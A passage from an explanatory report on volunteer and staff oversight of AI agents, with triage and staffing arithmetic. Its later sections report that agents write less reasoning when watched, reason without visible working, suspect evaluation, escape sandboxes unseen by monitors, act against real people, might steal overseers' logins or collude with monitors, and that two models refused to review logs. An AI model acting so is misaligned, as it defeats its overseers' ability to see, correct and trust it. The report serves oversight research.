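More worryingly, people became more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened among those who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. A reviewer might confirm three minor claims in an answer and conclude that the whole answer is true.

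Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but some questions may also have been misleading. If a web search turns up the same misconception that caused the AI's mistake, an unbiased person could also become more confident in the wrong answer. The study included a group that did the research without seeing the AI's answers, which can help separate the two explanations, but the group had only ten people. They averaged 73%, with scores ranging from 24 to 43 out of 48, and the best two beat all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers.

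That spread suggests that an operator might gain more from finding good reviewers than from giving every reviewer the same aid. It also suggests asking reviewers for their own view before they see the AI's. Both ideas need testing in a larger trial.

An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues in 2022 gave more hopeful results, with people and an AI together outperforming either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found signs that, on the factual questions, people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the AI. This works as long as people know things that the AI does not. The models in all these experiments are now old, and non-experts know fewer things that newer models do not.

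### Overseers who redid the work

Experts can have the opposite problem of trusting the AI too little to oversee it efficiently. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes four workshops with 12 computer scientists and psychologists who all had grading experience. The participants had 20 minutes to check whether an AI had marked 82 student answers correctly.

Most participants started grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They had less than 15 seconds per answer, which was too little time to finish the job properly. They described the work as inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless or bored. One participant blamed old habits, because the papers looked just like the exams they used to grade.

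On reflection, the participants preferred to check selected answers, such as those with full marks, no marks or a score just below the pass mark. One participant looked for students the AI might wrongly fail and found the work more satisfying than the others did. Some suggested removing the "accept" button from each answer so that people would be less inclined to judge every answer. Others were drawn to the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, much as Community Notes contributors seem to avoid difficult claims.

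The workshops collected opinions and did not establish which method catches the most errors. Checking only some of the answers can show that an AI makes mistakes, but it can miss most of them. If the AI had wrongly marked eight of the 82 answers, a careful check of 20 chosen at random would have about a 90% chance of including at least one error. But the sample would contain only about two of the eight on average, so most of the affected students would keep the wrong mark. An overseer therefore needs to know whether the job is to judge the system or to catch every error.

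### Ruling out what one knows to be wrong

Non-experts do best when they can recognise a failure on sight, as with a leaked card number, or when they have local knowledge that the developers lack. Legal and surgical questions are much harder to judge because errors don't look wrong to someone outside the field. Even an expert may know only one part of a problem.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes a way to evaluate AI using people who each have only partial knowledge. Each person only has to say whether the answer lies in their own field. A heart specialist, for example, may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it is not heart disease. From many such judgements, an operator can estimate how often an AI is right without knowing all the correct answers.

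Suppose an AI classifies each patient's disease as heart, lung, stomach or nerve. For each patient, the operator picks one of the four specialists at random and asks whether the disease is in their field. A yes gives the operator the correct answer, while a no rules out one wrong answer.

Now take 300 patients for whom the specialist said no. The AI chose the ruled-out disease for 30 of them, so it was definitely wrong about those. But each patient has three wrong answers, and the specialist ruled out only one of them, chosen at random. The 30 visible errors should therefore be about a third of all the errors. That makes 90 errors in 300 cases, an accuracy of 70%. The general formula is

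accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

where K is the number of possible answers and q is the share of cases in which the AI avoided the ruled-out one. Here, K is 4 and q is 90%, so accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

However, each judgement carries less information than a full answer. To estimate an accuracy of 70% with the same precision, the operator would need almost four times as many rule-outs as correct answers. With 16 possible answers and an AI that is right only 20% of the time, the operator would need 71 times as many.

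Random assignment is essential because specialists who could choose which answer to reject would probably pick the most obviously wrong one. The AI would usually have avoided that answer too, so it would look more accurate than it was. Mistakes are also magnified. Wrongly ruling out the correct disease in 2% of the 300 cases would lower the estimated accuracy from 70% to about 66%.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing sets of questions. On summaries of medical papers, they estimated a model's accuracy at 68.8% from rule-outs alone and 70.4% from correct answers. They also used rule-outs to improve AI agents, which then outperformed several hand-designed systems. However, they generated the judgements from answer keys instead of recruiting specialists, so the experiments show that the mathematics works but don't show that real people would know the limits of their own knowledge.

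The method is better suited to measuring an AI than to catching individual errors. In the example, it identifies 30 of the 90 mistakes, with no false alarms if the specialists are always right. It also needs questions with a fixed list of possible answers, and an agent's transcript rarely comes with such a list. Yin and colleagues suggest that investigators could sometimes create one, for example by asking the engineers responsible for each part of a product to confirm that a fault did not start there. Volunteers could do something similar only if somebody first divided the problem into parts the volunteers understood.

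## What the schemes share, where they differ, and what an AI oversight pool would need

Eight schemes have left enough of a record to compare. One of them, Operation Drawbridge, uses paid staff instead of volunteers.

| Scheme | Task | Triage | Redundancy | Checks on volunteers | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas border cameras | Spot crossings and smuggling on live video | None | None planned | An e-mail address | Sheriffs' deputies or the Border Patrol |
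| Internet Eyes | Spot theft on live shop video | None | Only the first alert counted | Identity check, fee and points | The shopkeeper |
| Operation Drawbridge | Spot people in still pictures | Motion sensors | Staff at two agencies | Paid staff | Nearby patrols |
| Snapshot Serengeti | Name animals in photos | Motion sensors | 5 to 25 viewers | None | Nobody needs to |
| Wikipedia patrols | Find and undo bad edits | Bots and scoring software | Other editors can reverse a decision | None at first | The patroller |
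| Reddit moderation | Remove posts that break rules | Keyword filters and user reports | Varies | Varies | The moderator |
| Community Notes | Write and rate corrections | Little, though users can request notes | Usually at least ten raters | Five ratings that match the outcome, before writing | X's software publishes the note |
| DEF CON contest | Make chatbots fail | Not needed | Judges reviewed accepted entries | Open to visitors | The companies |

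| Scheme | Base rate | Retention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas border cameras | No figure | No figure | 26 arrests by April 2010 |
| Internet Eyes | No figure | No figure | 1 of 12 alerts right in one small trial |
| Operation Drawbridge | No figure | Not applicable | 29,361 apprehensions in 2014 |
| Snapshot Serengeti | Animals in 27% of picture sets | No figure | 96.6% agreement with experts |
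| Wikipedia patrols | No figure | About 12% of well-meaning newcomers still editing after two months (2007) | Kept reversing bad edits when the main bot failed, but took almost twice as long |
| Reddit moderation | No figure | No figure | At least 466 hours of work a day (2020), accuracy unknown |
| Community Notes | No figure | 31% of authors from late 2024 still writing a year later | About 9% of notes published, 97% of a sample on vaccines accurate |
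| DEF CON contest | Not applicable | Not applicable | 42% of submissions accepted |

### Comparisons between the schemes

The missing base rates are the most serious gap, because without knowing how many incidents there were, nobody can work out how many the watchers missed. Only Snapshot Serengeti has a figure, and it comes from the volunteers' own answers, so it leaves out any animal they all overlooked.

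Judging selected items seems to work better than watching live feeds. Both public camera schemes produced few useful alerts, while Snapshot Serengeti's volunteers nearly matched experts. But naming a giraffe in a photo is much easier than deciding whether a man beside a river is a smuggler, and smugglers try to avoid the camera. The failures of Wikipedia's main bot provide a more convincing comparison, because the site and its volunteers stayed the same. They are good evidence that triage saves time, though they don't show that it makes people more accurate.

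The number of sign-ups is a poor guide to how much work a scheme will get. The 203,633 Texas volunteers watched for about five hours each over three and a half years. On Community Notes, 1% of authors wrote more than a third of the helpful notes. Community Notes authors stayed longer than Wikipedia newcomers, but this comparison is confounded because only the Community Notes authors had to qualify first.

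Alerts achieved more where somebody was ready to act on them, as on Wikipedia, than where they depended on a distant sheriff's office. This comparison is also confounded, because reverting a bad edit is much easier than catching a smuggler.

### Staffing a pool of readers

In the earlier example, 100 of a company's 1,000,000 daily transcripts are harmful, and having three people read each one would take 150,000 hours a day. Now suppose that software passes on only 10,000 transcripts, including 90 of the harmful ones. The reading falls to 1,500 hours. If each reader catches 80% of the harmful transcripts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, and the company acts when two of the three agree, the result is:

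true alerts = 90 × 89.6% ≈ 81

false alerts = 9,910 × 0.12% ≈ 12

One trained person could check all 93 alerts in a day, at five minutes each. The original design, with one reader per transcript and no triage, needed about 209 people.

The 1,500 daily hours could come from 1,500 people who each read an hour a day, or from 10,500 who each read an hour a week. If volunteers gave only five hours each before leaving, as in Texas, the company would need 300 new ones a day, compared with the roughly 160 a day who signed up in Texas.

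About 190 employees working eight-hour days could also do this much reading, which at $20 an hour would cost about $11 million a year. Reading every transcript three times would cost about $1.1 billion. Good triage therefore makes a volunteer pool manageable, but it also makes it easier for a large company to use employees instead.

### Why the results would probably be worse

A person can read about 750 words in three minutes, and some transcripts are vastly longer. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long. A token is a word or part of a word, and a person would need roughly 50 hours to read a million of them. METR's small team had AI do much of the analysis, at a cost of about $400,000. Volunteers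 would likewise have to work from extracts or summaries, and could not notice anything left out of them.

The triage in the example is also better than the AI auditors that Hall and Thompson tested. It catches 90% of harmful transcripts and wrongly passes on about 1% of the rest. On agent logs that people had already labelled, the best auditors caught nearly all the cases in which an agent cheated on a task and about 80% of those in which it hid its abilities, with a false alarm rate of 5%. In the example, software that caught 80% of harmful transcripts at that false alarm rate would pass on about 50,000 transcripts a day. Having three people read each one would take about 7,500 hours a day, and requiring two of the three to agree would produce 72 true alerts and 59 false ones.

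AI scanners detect some kinds of problem better than others. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) compared AI scanners with human graders, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and the hit rate. A scanner that looked for guessing scored 0.74, while one that looked for faulty tools scored 0.14. These scanners looked for flaws in tests of agents, not for dangerous behaviour, but a company would still be unwise to assume that software that is good at finding data leaks will also find sabotage.

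People may also do worse on the transcripts that the software selects, because many of the harmless ones will look suspicious, which is why the software passed them on. Each reader might, for example, catch only 70% of the harmful transcripts and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones. Different readers may also make the same mistakes.

| 10,000 transcripts, 90 of them harmful | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
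|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 81 | 12 | 87% |
| Half of errors shared | 78 | 102 | 43% |
| Transcripts harder to judge | 71 | 277 | 20% |
| Both | 70 | 571 | 11% |

Even in the last row, seven trained people could check the day's alerts, so the extra false alarms are manageable. However, 30 of the 100 harmful transcripts would go undetected.

Readers are more likely to repeat the software's errors if they can see its labels. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), one author reviewed 90 agent logs with the automatic labels in view, and for 67 of them confirmed every label in a single step. Such agreement is weak evidence that the labels were correct, though they may well have been. Volunteers should probably give their own answer before they see the software's.

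No volunteer would see the ten harmful transcripts that the software missed unless the company also sampled the other 990,000. A random sample of 1,000 a day would include a missed transcript only about once every three months. Sampling would be more useful for detecting a breakdown in the software than for finding individual misses. If the software began to miss 90 harmful transcripts a day, one would appear in the sample about every 11 days, although the readers might not recognise it.

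### Recruiting and testing readers

Gaube and colleagues argue that an organisation has to assign people to oversight and train them. They separate real-time oversight, which stops a single harmful output, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns over days or weeks so that developers can fix the system. Volunteers who read for an hour when they feel like it are better suited to systemic oversight, because a company that needs somebody to stop an agent within minutes can't wait for three volunteers to log in.

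Open recruitment followed by selection has worked reasonably well elsewhere. Community Notes contributors earn the right to write notes, and the organisers of an American red-teaming event chose a smaller team from its highest scorers. Selection may matter a great deal, since scores varied widely in the small group that researched hard questions without seeing AI answers.

Seeded tests would help identify good readers. It takes roughly 20 tests to tell a reader who catches 80% of incidents from one who catches half. At the earlier rate of one test every half hour, that would take ten hours of reading, and the average Texas volunteer had left by then. A company would do better to give volunteers a batch of tests at the start and fewer later.

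Triage also makes the tests less artificial, because volunteers reading only the selected stream would see about 12 planted incidents for each real one, compared with more than 1,000 if they read everything. The planted incidents could be copies of real ones with the names changed. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that the company tests its automated monitors with recorded incidents and simulated attacks, among other methods, and volunteers could receive the same material. The airport studies suggest first checking whether people can tell that the tests are fake.

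### Assigning transcripts at random

Random assignment would stop volunteers from picking only the easy transcripts and make sabotage harder. If 5% of readers secretly wanted to protect an agent and never flagged anything, the chance that at least two of the three people randomly assigned a given transcript were saboteurs would be about 0.7%. If readers could choose their transcripts, two saboteurs could both pick the one they wanted to protect. Even with random assignment, saboteurs would lower the combined hit rate from 89.6% to about 85%, because honest readers also miss things.

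Purely random assignment would send computer code to people who cannot read it. A company could instead assign each transcript at random among people who have passed tests on that kind of work. The groups would have to be large, since a saboteur in a group of ten would see almost a third of the group's transcripts.

### Privacy and pay

Volunteers could leak private transcripts, as an Internet Eyes viewer apparently did with a shop video. Removing names and account numbers would help, but it can also remove evidence a reader needs, such as where an agent sent a customer list. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that someone overseeing a medical AI may need a patient's details to judge its recommendation. The simplest solution is to keep volunteers away from customers' data and give them transcripts from tests or from users who have agreed to share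 them, though they would then oversee only part of what the agents do.

The evidence on pay is mixed. Rewards improved the search for rare targets in laboratory studies, but a bonus of $15 for each correct answer did not stop people from becoming more confident in an AI's mistakes. Internet Eyes shows that a payment scheme can easily reward the wrong behaviour, such as leaving a page open or sending an alert before anyone else. Paying readers by the hour, as long as they keep passing seeded tests, avoids both problems but would make them more like employees. America Online's $15 million settlement with its former volunteers suggests that misjudging workers' legal status can be expensive.

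### Appeals and escalation

Three groups might have reason to appeal. Customers may object when the company stops their agent. Volunteers may think the company was wrong to remove them, which is a real risk if it judges people by how often they agree with others, as X's filter does. A reader outvoted by the other two readers may also be right, and so have reason to appeal.

In the staffing example, the company could act on that reader's flag alone. If a single flag were enough to send a transcript to trained staff, they would receive 89 true alerts and about 580 false ones each day, instead of 81 and 12, and checking them would take seven people instead of one. Requiring agreement makes sense when staff would otherwise face 20,000 alerts, but after good triage it saves little work and misses eight real incidents a day. With harder transcripts, single flags would produce many more false alarms,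 so a company would have to test both rules.

Staff would also need the authority and time to act on what they found, which many Texas sheriffs' offices lacked. OpenAI's description of its internal monitoring lists probes that read a model's internal signals, an AI reviewer, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation before any human response. IT Brief UK reports that moderate alerts went to the company's safety oversight and security teams. A volunteer pool could send alerts to the same teams, but only if somebody had agreed in advance how many extra alerts those teams would take.

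### How AI logs differ from a border

A company can store an agent's transcript, show it to ten people and look at it again a year later, whereas nobody can go back and review a border crossing that went unseen. The company can also take random samples and plant incidents to measure what share readers catch, which Texas never could. Readers don't have to be online when something happens, but a reader who finds a leak the next day cannot prevent it.

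Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, whereas one smuggler's route may reveal little about another's. Suppose a faulty model leaks data in the same way in ten transcripts a day, and readers have a 20% chance of catching each leak. If their misses are independent, they have an 89% chance of catching at least one that day, and engineers can then search for the rest. A crowd with a low hit rate could therefore still be very useful for finding repeated faults, though it would have only one chance to catch a single deliberate act of sabotage.

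Other differences make AI harder to watch. Almost anyone can recognise a person in a photo, but many agent transcripts consist of code and technical commands. The agent also writes much of the record, so it can describe a harmful action in reassuring terms. METR found that the AI it used for its investigation often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it read. Human readers may well do the same.

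The record may also become less informative. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working. The previous best was about six minutes. A volunteer looking for a bad intention in an agent's written reasoning will not find it if the agent did not need to write it down.

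An agent may also behave differently when it suspects a test. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs in one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether somebody was evaluating it. This doesn't show that the model behaved better as a result, but it makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. If volunteers read only test transcripts to protect customers' privacy, they might see better behaviour than the agents show with customers.

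Telling agents about the volunteers could backfire too. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told a monitor was watching, so a similar warning might leave volunteers with less to read. Seeded tests of the volunteers avoid this problem because the company can prepare the transcripts without telling the agents.

### Threats to the overseers

People who can stop or expose an AI system may become targets. Ditz and colleagues, several of whom work at Germany's federal office for information security, examined human oversight as a security engineer would examine a computer system. They describe how attackers could trick overseers into revealing their passwords, bribe or threaten them, or get hired to sabotage the work. Attackers could also flood the oversight software with traffic so that nobody can use it. The analysis does not estimate how often such attacks happen.

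AI agents could be among the attackers. Ditz and colleagues suggest that an agent with access to badly secured tools might steal an overseer's login and pose as them, bypassing the oversight entirely. In August 2026 AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. That is different from attacking an overseer, but it makes the threat harder to dismiss. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened agents' internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran.

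A large pool offers more targets than a small team. If one login in 100 were stolen each year, a pool of 1,500 volunteers would lose 15 a year and a team of 20 would lose one every five years. But a volunteer's login should be much less useful to a thief. If it only gave access to read and flag a few randomly chosen transcripts, a thief could leak those transcripts but not approve an agent's actions or switch anything off. Bribing volunteers would also be inefficient if nobody could predict which three would receive a given transcript.

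Volunteers are easier to harm in other ways. They work from home, often on their own computers, and have no security department to call. Many members of the Facebook group for Texas watchers had public profiles, which anyone they reported could have found. Ditz and colleagues recommend training people to recognise manipulation, making them declare conflicts of interest and giving them a secure way to report threats. That reporting channel should probably lead outside the company, in case the pressure comes from inside it. A pool would also need to keep its members' names secret from the public and from one another.

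### Trained staff and automated monitors

A small trained team has clear advantages. The company can give its members access to private data, teach them what normal work looks like and tell them when they are wrong. With suitable training, they could also meet the EU AI Act's requirements for overseers. Trained airport screeners and specialist camera operators generally stayed effective during long watches.

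Training does not prevent every miss, since even experienced camera watchers can overlook something they were not expecting. Nobody has compared how volunteers and trained staff perform on the same agent transcripts. Until somebody does, the main reasons to prefer staff are their access, authority and reliability, rather than proof that they notice more.

Automated monitors are best suited to do the first reading, because only software can read everything. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor caught every incident that employees reported separately over five months, as well as others that employees had not reported. The monitor did better than employees who happened to notice something during other work, but this comparison doesn't show how many incidents both missed. Many of the monitor's roughly 1,000 moderate alerts also came from the company's own deliberate tests.

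Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but that the ones they tested are not good enough where it is vital to catch nearly every case. Two of the newest models they tried, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the logs. The researchers think different instructions might have got them to do it, but a company would want to discover such refusals before relying on a model as a monitor.

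AI agents may also be getting harder to monitor. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 interviews with experts for *Loss of Oversight*, and expected the foundations of AI oversight to erode unless somebody intervened. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found that some of the properties they were tracking had weakened faster than they expected, as they reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*.

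In one AISI experiment, a monitor saw only an agent's actions. In the weakest of the simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can reach), 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

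These results don't justify replacing the monitors with volunteers, who would read the same actions with less technical knowledge. A better reason to involve people is that they are independent of the models. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) observe in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and these monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside the companies. A monitor and an agent built from the same model could share a blind spot, and in the worst case the monitor might protect the agent.

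Volunteers from outside the company would not share that weakness. But monika_j and Hobbhahn propose a different remedy, in which independent evaluators work inside the developer and test its claims about its monitors, such as the claim that they cover every use of its agents and would detect one that went rogue. OpenAI has agreed to a first pilot. A few such evaluators could examine private logs that no company would show to thousands of strangers. However, they would depend on the developer for access more than a public crowd testing a released model does.
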